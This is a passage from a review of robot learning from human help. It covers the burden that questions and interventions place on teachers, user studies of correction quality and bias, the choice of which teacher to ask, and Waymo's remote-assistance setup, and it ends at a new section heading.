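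A robot can also let the teacher choose the subject. In one method Bıyık describes, people watch a single movement and say in their own words what should change, such as cutting a cake into larger slices. Learning took almost half as much time as with comparisons, partly because what people choose to mention shows what they care about. A teacher could also mention a latch that no one had put on the list this way, but someone who has only seen the robot open ordinary drawers has little reason to think of one.

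## User studies of what questions cost the teacher

A query budget limits the number of questions, but two questions can demand very different amounts of time and effort from the teacher. Suppose a remote operator is writing a report when a robot calls about a slipping cup. She has to stop writing, find the right screen and work out what has happened, which may take longer than the ten seconds of steering that follow. Then she has to find her place in the report again. The burden of a question includes the time to answer it, the time to switch attention to it and back, the mental effort, and the other work left undone. Researchers can time the answers and measure how much of a second task people complete. They mostly measure mental effort with questionnaires, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX).

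### The price of a switch

*ThriftyDAgger* defines the burden on the teacher in one episode as

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the expected number of times that control passes to the teacher, and I is the expected number of actions the teacher takes in each intervention. L is the delay caused by switching to the robot and back, measured in time steps of one action each.

For example, suppose L is 20 and a robot needs 100 actions of help. If it makes ten requests of 10 actions each, the burden is 10 × (20 + 10) = 300. If it makes two requests of 50 actions each, the burden is 2 × (20 + 50) = 140. Without any delay, the burden would be 100 in both cases.

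The formula can also be applied to the simulated peg test described earlier, where ThriftyDAgger's 84 interventions took 4,153 steps and SafeDAgger's 334 took 1,540. ThriftyDAgger imposes a smaller burden than SafeDAgger only if each switch takes longer than about 10 steps. HG-DAgger had 124 interventions and 1,705 steps, which raises the break-even point to about 61 steps. People in the paper's user study needed roughly two seconds per action, so these break-even delays are about 20 seconds and two minutes. LazyDAgger had fewer interventions and fewer steps than ThriftyDAgger, so its burden is smaller however long a switch takes, but it produced a worse policy.

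The comparison with HG-DAgger understates the burden of human gating, because the formula omits the time a teacher spends watching. The formula also assigns every switch the same burden, whatever the teacher was doing beforehand.

### Ten people, three robots and a card game

The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* had ten participants aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics. Each supervised three simulated robots putting rings over pegs. With the three robot-gated methods, the participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, until a chime signalled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens and helped each waiting robot in turn before going back to the game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing, and decided for themselves when to step in. Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps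 each.

| Method | Interventions | Teacher's actions | Time spent steering | Robots' successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 533 s of 793 s | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 448 s of 613 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 415 s of 610 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 365 s of 626 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people found 58% more pairs than with the next-best method, and the robots succeeded 80% more often. Each robot stood idle for 26 steps on average, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger and 38 for SafeDAgger. Afterwards, participants rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and clearly higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. People found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once, and complained that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in nearly identical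 situations.

Ten people are enough to show that differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but too few to measure them precisely. If the published spreads are standard deviations, a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent gives a gain of about 20% to 95% in card pairs and about 45% to 115% in robot successes. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger in the number of actions could easily be due to chance. All the participants did the same task, so adding more people would not show whether the results hold for other tasks.

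The card scores also give less evidence of harm from interruptions than one might expect. After subtracting steering time, people had about 260 seconds for the game with ThriftyDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger. They found about 7.6 pairs per free minute with ThriftyDAgger and 6.4 with each of the other two, even though SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. So most of ThriftyDAgger's advantage in the game came from leaving people more time to play. Frequent switching did frustrate people, and interruptions may do more harm to work that is harder to resume than a card game, such as writing a report.

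Even with ThriftyDAgger, these robots failed so often that a participant had to intervene about every 80 seconds and spent more than half the session steering. The study is good evidence about a fleet of poorly trained robots but provides little evidence about a robot that needs help once a day.

### Verdicts, demonstrations and questions about features

The type of question also affects the cost. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink by guiding its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions from a script:

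- For the cereal, it made a pouring movement and asked whether that was right. Cakmak and Thomaz call this a label query.
- For the salt, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration from there.
- For the drink, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights, and showed what it meant with its arm.

| Type of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked easiest | Ranked hardest | Ranked smartest |
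|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

Label questions were quickest to answer, and most people ranked them easiest, although the differences in ease were not statistically significant. The average time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds without several cases in which the experimenter had to repeat the question. Participants clearly preferred feature questions only when asked which type was smartest. That may still matter, because Cakmak and Thomaz had earlier found that teachers sometimes ignore a question they consider bad.

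Giving a demonstration took about seven times as long as giving a verdict, but the teacher also had to watch Simon carry out the movement before judging it. With the question included, a demonstration took 31 seconds, less than twice the 17 seconds for a verdict. Fitzgerald and colleagues used illustrative costs of 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a verdict when choosing between question types. That ratio of 4 to 1 falls between the two measured ratios. A team could make verdicts even quicker by replaying recorded movements at high speed.

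Each type of question was paired with only one skill, so part of the difference may be due to the skill rather than the type of question. The questions were also written by hand. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend relying mainly on feature questions, but say that these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand.

This advice comes partly from a separate study of how people ask questions. Twelve participants watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and could ask the experimenter anything about how to do them. Of their questions, 82% concerned features, 14% asked for a verdict and only 4% asked for a demonstration. About four in five were yes-or-no questions. In 62% of their questions, participants also pointed at objects or acted out what they meant, which a robot with an arm can imitate.

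### Asking during the work or afterwards

A robot can avoid interrupting its teacher by saving its questions for later, but the teacher then has to remember what happened. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared asking during a task with asking afterwards, in a study of 18 people who wore smart glasses while tidying household objects. The aim was to teach a robot who owned each object, how people used it and where it belonged. In one round, participants decided what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in a third it saved its questions until they had finished.

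Overall workload was almost the same in all three rounds, at 3.0 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale, but the source of the effort changed. People rated the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 when they chose what to teach, compared with 2.9 and 2.7 in the two rounds when the robot asked. They had more trouble recalling how they had handled the objects when questions came after the task (5.3) than during it (3.6). The recall score comes from a single questionnaire item, because the three items meant to measure recall did not agree well enough to combine. Questions during the task seemed more disruptive than questions after it (3.2 compared with 2.3), but that difference is tentative.

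Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to choose what to teach. A robot could reasonably save its questions until the end for people who prefer that. But if it waits to ask about a slipping cup, the teacher may have to recreate the scene.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews the joystick study by Hou and Eiben described earlier. According to the review, collecting all the demonstrations before training led to redundant demonstrations, took longer and imposed a higher mental workload than answering the robot's requests as it learned. Requests can therefore save the teacher effort, despite the interruptions, if they reduce the number of demonstrations of what the robot already knows.

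### Alerts from a real robot

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts on a physical four-legged robot exploring outdoors. Twenty people, most of them novices, followed the robot's progress on a map and placed a waypoint whenever it needed guidance. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not give it their full attention. Each person did three ten-minute sessions.

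In one session the robot gave no alerts, so the person had to decide when to step in (human gating) while doing a second job. In another, it raised an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it used a rule learned from 134 simulated missions, which made an alert more likely when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress alone and a person seemed likely to help.

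| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule did significantly better than both alternatives on area explored and workload. This is the most direct evidence here that good alerts help a busy supervisor, because all three sessions included the same second task. Participants said they found alerts most useful when they were absorbed in checking photographs. The published measures do not include how well they checked the photographs, so the study cannot show whether alerts left them more time to do it.

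People rated the alerts as almost equally useful under the two rules, even though the learned rule raised fewer. Trust did not differ significantly across the three sessions. The interventions only got the robot moving again and did not serve as training data. Even the learned rule raised an alert about once a minute, and a ten-minute session is too short to show how people respond to such alerts over a working day.

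### Sharing one teacher among ten robots

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on a teacher who serves several robots that are learning at the same time. It takes measurements from one robot and multiplies them:

load = N · (intervention time / robot's running time),

where N is the number of robots. A robot learning to handle a test tube needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten such robots would occupy a teacher for 30.8% of the time. For the other three tasks, the estimates range from 8.5% to 23.6%.

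The paper calculates this rather than measuring it in a trial with ten robots, and the formula leaves out the time the teacher spends switching between robots. If the 42 seconds consist of six 7-second interventions and each switch takes 10 seconds, each robot needs 102 seconds of the teacher's time, and the load for ten robots rises to about 75%.

An average load also does not show how long robots wait. With the original figures, if robots call at independent times, a robot that asks for help would find the teacher busy with one of the other nine about a quarter of the time. Several robots may ask at once if something unexpected affects them all, such as a new kind of container in their warehouse.

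### Watching for a failure that seldom comes

With human gating, a person has to notice when the robot is in trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people watched simulated robots learn three tasks and took over when they thought it necessary. The robots made less progress just before takeovers than at other times, so people tended to step in once a robot had stalled. Interventions took more effort than demonstrations for every participant, relative to the length of an optimal solution.

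A stalled robot stays stalled until someone notices, and participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues relied on similar signs, such as the robot slowing down. A cup that slips and falls within half a second leaves no time to notice a problem. Someone who waits for visible trouble would record how to clean up after the fall, but not how to prevent it.

People also become worse at noticing brief events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Mackworth's experiments of 1948. They describe two possible causes: observers may find it harder to tell a real event from a harmless one, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting anything. Telling observers to step in early might counter the demand for stronger evidence, but it probably wouldn't help them tell the events apart.

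*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that vigilance in laboratory tasks usually begins to decline within 15 minutes, and sometimes within 8 under demanding conditions. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites studies in which even highly trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous monitoring. None of this research involved people teaching robots, so the figures may not apply to them exactly, but watching a robot fold shirts probably wouldn't hold attention better than watching swimmers.

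Seeing a failure may restore attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked a software agent's work, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and the paper describes the evidence as suggestive. If the effect is real, it is a problem for human gating, because a robot that fails once in 2,000 attempts usually completes many tasks correctly between failures.

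### Which is cheaper when failures are rare

In the earlier example, a robot ran for 10,000 episodes and asked for help in 100 of them. If an episode lasts one minute, watching them all takes 167 hours. If a person needs 30 seconds to switch to each call and a minute to help, answering all 100 takes two and a half hours.

The switch may take much longer when calls are rare. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that when automation seldom fails, operators become passive supervisors and may struggle to understand a failure and choose the right response. Someone who has not thought about the robot for a week is probably no better prepared. But even if each switch took five minutes, the 100 calls would take only 10 hours. Watching the robots instead would take about 17 hours, even for someone who could watch ten at once.

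Asking therefore takes far less of the teacher's time per rare example in this case. The calls take 2.5 hours and catch four of the five rare events, or about 38 minutes per example. A perfect watcher would catch all five but would spend 33 hours per example.

The employer saves money only if the teacher can do something else between calls. An operator who must answer within seconds has to stay near the controls. If that operator has no other work to do there and no other robot to help, the employer still pays for the same 167 hours.

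When failures are rare, most calls also look pointless. In the example, 96 of the 100 calls do not concern the rare event, whereas in the study by Jiang and colleagues, well over half of the learned alerts led to an intervention and progress. No user study described here tested how long people keep answering carefully when almost every call is unnecessary.

A watcher's main advantage is that they may notice a failure the robot's own rule misses, such as the slip with the transparent cup. But they would have to stay attentive for hours, and vigilance research gives little reason to expect that. A team could use some of the 150 or more hours saved to have people review a random sample of recordings in sessions of less than 10 minutes, when they are most likely to notice such a slip.

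## User studies of mistakes and bias in the answers

A robot that asks at the right moment can still get a wrong answer. Suppose a robot asks about five slipping cups, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that two or more are wrong is 8%. Of 5,000 answers about an ordinary grasp, about 500 would be wrong, but the share would almost certainly stay between 8% and 12%, and the policy could learn from the other 4,500. With only five answers, one wrong answer is a fifth of the robot's data on slipping cups. If the team repeats rare examples during training, it also repeats any mistakes in them, and tests of the finished robot will seldom reveal those mistakes.

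The team could put each question to three people and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance of at least one wrong answer about the five cups then falls to 13%, but the team has to pay for 15 answers instead of five. Voting also works better for labels and comparisons than for demonstrations. If one person steers left of an obstacle and another steers right, both may be correct, but averaging their demonstrations would steer the robot into the obstacle.

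Voting helps less if people make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from something that misleads everyone, such as a camera angle that hides the slip. A vote of three is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more voters can't bring the rate below 5%.

Voting therefore reduces random errors, such as a twitch of the joystick, but not a systematic bias that pushes most people's answers in the same direction. People may also react late, giving an answer that suits the moment it arrives but not the moment the robot needed it. Their answers may also depend on how the robot behaves or asks. All four problems can occur even if the team has chosen its questions well, so they add to the bias from selective labelling.

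### Corrections that lose ground

The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study described earlier were all familiar with controlling robots remotely. Their 24 runs included about 40,000 steps under human control. To score these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and estimated how long the robot would need to reach the goal after any action.

Many of the corrections were poor:

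- The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to the per-participant results. Choosing between the two actions by tossing a coin would give 50%.
- In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. In 83.0%, it made slower progress than the reference policy would have made.
- On average, the estimated time to the goal after a person's correcting action was 3.16 times the shortest possible, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations.

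The last result probably makes the corrections look worse than they were. An action that wastes two steps scores 3 if the goal is one step away, but only 1.02 if the goal is 100 steps away. The reference policy also represents just one way of doing the task, so someone who begins a sound grasp from the left may score badly because the policy grasps from the right. Participants also had to steer with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, which made the work harder. Still, a difference in style doesn't easily explain a takeover that leaves the robot further from the goal.

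These results matter for methods that treat every correction as good. Amin and colleagues, for example, label all operator corrections as positive when training π*0.6. Their trained operators may well give better corrections than the participants in *Q-OIL*, but this would have to be measured.

These people tended to step in once the robot had stalled. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they took over. The best simple rule predicted an intervention when the robot was sufficiently worse off than it had been nine steps earlier. It identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

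### People are stricter with a competent robot

Many learning methods assume that people correct a robot when it is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into holes 64 times and could push the arm towards the correct hole at any time. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

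Half of the participants supervised a weak robot and half a competent one.

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that would succeed without help | 25% | 75% |
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good placements that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot and distrust the weak one. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm took a direct path, people corrected the competent robot with 14% of the path left, compared with 5% for the weak one.

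People's standards shifted in the same direction, so asking more people would not remove the effect. The shift also changes what a lack of correction means. Based on the averages in the table, about a quarter of the placements that people let the weak robot finish were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% and 7.1%, and conclude that a lack of correction is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is competent. This conclusion is doubtful because those two figures do not fit their other results.

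If a robot failed once in 2,000 attempts and people corrected 9.8% of the good attempts, the dataset would contain about 196 needless corrections for every failure. Wang and colleagues argue that needless corrections do less harm than missed failures, because the person still guides the arm to the right hole, whereas a missed failure can look like a success. But a team searching its corrections for rare failures would have to sort through the needless ones.

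The competent robot still failed one placement in four, and the sessions were short, so the study cannot show whether people stay as strict with a robot that almost never fails. The vigilance research described earlier suggests they would start to miss failures.

### Does the way the robot asks change the answer?

A robot's movement can also influence the person who has to correct it. Wang and colleagues compared direct paths with paths that exaggerated the direction of the goal and paths that at first pointed towards a wrong goal. They found no significant effect on how often people missed failures or made needless corrections. The study had only ten people for each combination of path and competence, so it may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

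Spoken requests influence answers more clearly. In the coffee study by Merker and colleagues, people gave contradictory examples because they understood the robot's request about the laptop differently, not because they were careless.

None of the studies reported here compares two wordings of the same question. People might approve more grips when asked "Is this grip safe?" than when asked "What is wrong with this grip?", particularly if they are busy and the robot's last 50 plans were fine. This would matter for systems like ASKDAGGER, in which the robot shows the teacher a plan and approving it is faster than correcting it. A team could easily test for this effect by showing people the same recorded plans, some of them faulty, with different wordings.

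### What the timing of a correction reveals

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from the same placement task, with 120 people, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Many people waited until the arm had almost finished moving before they corrected it. The analysis put all corrections from the first 70% of the movement in one group, because even earlier ones made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to study separately.

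A late correction leaves misleading data in the dataset. If a robot records ten actions per second and the teacher reacts one second late, the dataset will contain ten bad actions without a correction. Penalising the actions just before the teacher takes over might help, but RLIF, which does this, failed to learn within the allowed number of steps when people supervised it in the *Q-OIL* experiments.

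Timing can also be useful information. If someone grabs the arm just as it passes the red hole, the red hole is probably where they wanted the shape to go. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation:

1. A neural network learns from past episodes when people tend to intervene, given the arm's path and the right goal. Its inputs include how directly the arm is heading for the goal, how steadily it moves and how efficient its path is.
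2. When someone grabs the arm, the system considers many possible goals and uses the network to estimate how likely an intervention at that moment would be for each one.
3. A second model estimates how likely each goal is from where the person grabbed the arm and the direction in which they first pushed it.
4. The system combines the two estimates for each goal g as

P(g) ∝ P(time | g)^0.8 · P(place and direction | g)^0.2,

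and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the movement, the combined estimate was closer to the true goal than either estimate alone. When the analysis also included later corrections, the combined estimate was worse than the one based on place and direction alone. Timing also didn't help if the system waited until the person let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

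The method could help a robot react sooner once a person has intervened. But it needs many past interventions to learn from, which a team won't have for a rare event. It also cannot recover anything the person didn't show because they intervened late.

### Modelling the decision to step in

If a person watches a robot and does nothing, that also says something about the robot's actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a model of the decision to intervene to learn from both kinds of moment. In their model, a person steps in if their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

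P(step in | s) = average over a of Φ( ln π_h(a | s) − average over a′ of ln π_h(a′ | s) − c ).

Here, s is the state, a the action the person would take, a′ the action they expect from the robot, and π_h the person's policy. The model assumes that people choose better actions more often, so the difference between the logarithms measures how much better a is than a′. The number c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at 0.

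Suppose a robot's hand moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The person's own action might be 3 points better than the one they expect from the robot if the jar is glass, but only 1 point better if it is plastic. With c = 2, the person steps in with probability Φ(1), or 84%, for the glass jar and Φ(−1), or 16%, for the plastic one.

MILE trains the robot as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over whenever they like. The system records every step, with or without an intervention.
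2. One neural network estimates what the person expects the robot to do. A second network, the policy, estimates what the person would do.
3. The formula combines the two into a probability of intervention at each step.
4. Training adjusts both networks to match when the person stepped in, and also adjusts the policy to match what the person did. Both goals have equal weight.

In a test, a physical robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a hole with very little clearance. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, MILE reached a success rate of 80%, while methods that relied more directly on copying had barely improved. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated teacher intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave MILE an advantage.

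Korkmaz and Bıyık then checked the formula against ten people who supervised the same physical task. The supervisors intervened at about 30–40% of steps. The model predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

The model uses only the current state, whereas the people in *Q-OIL* reacted to a stretch of poor progress. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do, which is a greater problem for rare behaviours. Someone who has seen a robot carry 1,000 cups safely expects it to do the same with the next one. If they do not react when the cup starts to slip, the model may treat the lack of reaction as evidence that the grip was good enough.

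### Using corrections as hints

The learning method proposed in *Q-OIL* does not require corrections to be right. The robot learns by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task, and each correction only makes some actions more attractive to try:

1. When a person takes over, the system adds a small bonus b to the reward for each step under human control.
2. A first network, the task critic, predicts future reward without any bonuses.
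3. A second network, the optimistic critic, learns the value r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′), where r is the ordinary reward, γ a discount, and Q_task the task critic's prediction for the next state and action.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. It also copies the corrections, but with a weight of only about 0.1.

The separate critics limit the bonus to the steps under human control. With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the states before the takeover, and the robot could learn to get into trouble because help would follow. If a correction doesn't help the robot complete the task, the task reward eventually outweighs the bonus.

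On a physical arm with one supervisor, the method achieved 10–50% higher success rates than the competing methods across three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. Two further tasks used a pretrained VLA on a two-armed robot. The comparison method was the same but without the bonus.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% |
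| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% |
| Training steps under human control, bottle task | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Training steps under human control, coffee task | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result is convincing for the two policies tested, because each was tried 30 times. In the coffee task each was tried only ten times, so a difference of four successes could be due to chance.

The clearest evidence about mistakes comes from a simulation in which the researchers varied the quality of the corrections. When the simulated teacher always succeeded at the task, most methods learned well, including those that simply copied the teacher. The method's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, who succeeded 42% to 58% of the time.

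Treating corrections as hints works better for frequent mistakes than for rare ones. The robot has to try an action several times to learn whether a hint was good, and a 1-in-2,000 event gives it few chances. The bonus also loses influence as corrections become a smaller share of the stored experience. One corrected slip among 100,000 ordinary steps would have little effect beyond its small contribution to the copying. Staging the slip, as suggested earlier, would give the robot more practice.

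### Separating recovery from fumbling

People find some robots much harder to take over than others. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes a humanoid robot with 50 controlled dimensions across its body and hands. Operators wore motion-capture equipment and a VR headset, and tried to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitated or pulled the hand back before making progress, a period the researchers call the adaptation stage.

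Their method keeps the useful part of the takeover and discounts the fumbling:

1. The team divides each recording into the robot's own attempt, the adaptation stage and the recovery.
2. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs 500. The end of the adaptation stage also costs 500, so everything that led up to it looks bad, while the recovery does not.
3. A neural network learns to predict the remaining points from the camera image and the instruction. It learns from robot recordings and from videos of people doing the task by hand.
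4. The system labels the 30% of actions with the greatest estimated improvement as positive and the others as negative. The VLA then learns from both, much as π*0.6 does.

In step 3, the network gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose that, from a half-erased whiteboard, half the recordings finish in 100 more steps and half in 300. The ordinary average is −200 points, but if the network weights the better outcomes nine times as heavily, it predicts −120. An action that leads to a finish in 150 steps then counts as worse than expected instead of better, so the robot learns only from the efficient recoveries.

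Over three rounds of data collection, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Each round also added new data, so these gains do not isolate the effect of handling bad corrections. Poor corrections can make a robot perform worse than it would with none. HG-DAgger, which copied all the human actions from the same kind of takeover, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

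Placing the 500-point penalty at the start of the takeover, before the fumbling, lowered success at erasing from 65% to 50%, with everything else the same. The difference is three successes in 20 attempts, which is weak evidence on its own. Favouring good outcomes is also risky when there are few examples, because among five recoveries from a slip, a clumsy catch that happened to work could look like the best one.

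### Choosing whom to ask

The methods above try to make better use of imperfect answers, but a team with several teachers can also try to get better answers by choosing whom to ask. Suppose an expert is right 98% of the time and a novice 80% of the time. Matching the expert by majority vote takes nine novices, even if their errors are independent. The expert is the better choice if hiring them costs less than hiring nine novices.

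The most accurate teacher isn't always the most informative, however. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, apply the earlier formula for comparisons to teachers who differ in accuracy. A teacher prefers option A to option B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap)),

where the gap is how much better A is, and β is the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the robot already knows that setting a slipping cup down is better than carrying on, but not whether it is better by 1 point or by 4. A teacher with β = 10 will almost certainly choose to set the cup down in either case, so the robot learns nothing new. A teacher with β = 0.5 makes that choice 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 4. That teacher's mistakes help reveal the size of the gap, which the robot needs if it has to weigh a dropped cup against a delay.

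The paper's selection rule works as follows:

1. The system draws two options to compare.
2. For each teacher, it considers both possible answers and calculates how far its beliefs about the reward would still be from the truth on average.
3. It asks the teacher for whom this expected error is smallest.
4. It updates its beliefs, giving the answer a weight that depends on the teacher's β, and repeats the process until it is sufficiently certain.

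In experiments, this rule did better than always asking the most accurate teacher. It requires the value of every teacher's β in advance and does not account for what the teachers cost.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for asking each teacher and let the system plan several steps ahead. At each step, the system can either act on its current estimates or ask a teacher. The paper also shows how to estimate β from a teacher's past choices. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, choosing both when to ask and whom to ask worked better than asking only during a fixed initial period or choosing teachers at random. Neither paper tests the method on robots.

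A single accuracy score for each teacher can also be misleading, because someone who is good at pouring may be bad at opening drawers. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes robots that choose a teacher separately for each kind of outcome, based on how much progress that teacher has helped them make. For a behaviour that comes up once a year, the robot has no record of progress, so it has to guess from the teachers' performance on other tasks.

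Estimating expertise without known right answers also takes a lot of data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports simulations in which each demonstrator supplied 5,000 samples. When all the demonstrators had low expertise, the estimates were less accurate with fewer demonstrators. A team with three operators and five recorded slips would have far less data. It could instead stage a few slips for which the right response is known and see who handles them best.

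### Are teachers less reliable in rare situations?

People may also make more mistakes in situations they have rarely encountered, but none of the studies reported here tested this. If the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one wrong answer among five would rise from 41% to 83%, and a majority vote of three people would be wrong 22% of the time. If 60% of people misjudged the situation, a majority vote of three would be wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

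There is some indirect evidence of such a problem. The operators in *ROVE* hesitated when they took over from a robot in an awkward pose. In the competence study by Wang and colleagues, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. But a robot close to failure is hard to control even for someone who has often handled that situation, and Wang's participants were still getting used to the robot and the placement task. Unfamiliarity could also reduce some errors, because people may look more carefully at something strange.

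An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same staged problem, such as a drawer with a hidden latch. Both groups would have had equal practice with the robot, but only one would have practised with such drawers. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 answers from each group. Each person can encounter the latch for the first time only once, so the experiment would need about 400 people, or fewer if each person faced several different problems.

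## Evidence from robotaxis and home robots in service

Waymo's driverless taxis cover more than four million miles a week, and when a situation confuses one, it can ask a remote worker for help. No experiment described so far tested asking on this scale. The taxis ask so that they can finish their trips, while most of the robots in the experiments asked in order to learn. Asking for help does not mean that a company also trains its cars on the answers, or that the cars ask about the situations that matter most.

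### How a Waymo car asks

Waymo's system is robot-gated. In its letter to US Senator Edward Markey of 17 February 2026, the company explains that its remote workers, called Remote Assistance agents, do not watch cars and wait for trouble. A car contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The letter gives no formula for ambiguity, so an outsider can't tell whether the trigger resembles novelty, risk or something else. The rest of the process is clearer, partly because Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows the agents' screens:

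1. The car sends a request, and the system assigns it to a free agent with the right certificate for that kind of request.
2. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
3. The agent answers the car's question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now show, and follows or rejects it.
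5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car.

The simplest requests are for an agent to check whether the car is occupied or clean. Others are questions about the road, such as which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. The car stays in control throughout. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited before following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

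Waymo says its agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. Little of that time is signal delay, which has a one-way median of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Waymo also says the requests are not designed to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do by itself. The system therefore suits problems that can wait, like an unusual road closure, much better than emergencies like a scooter falling in front of the car.

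About 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they serve a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Each agent covers about 43 cars, and each ride takes about 1.8 minutes of agent time, including time spent waiting for requests. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, having a person watch each one would take about 267,000 hours a week, compared with fewer than 12,000 for the agents. These figures leave out roadside crews and other staff, but they are strong evidence that a robot-gated service can run on a small fraction of the attention that constant supervision would take.

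### Do the answers become training data?

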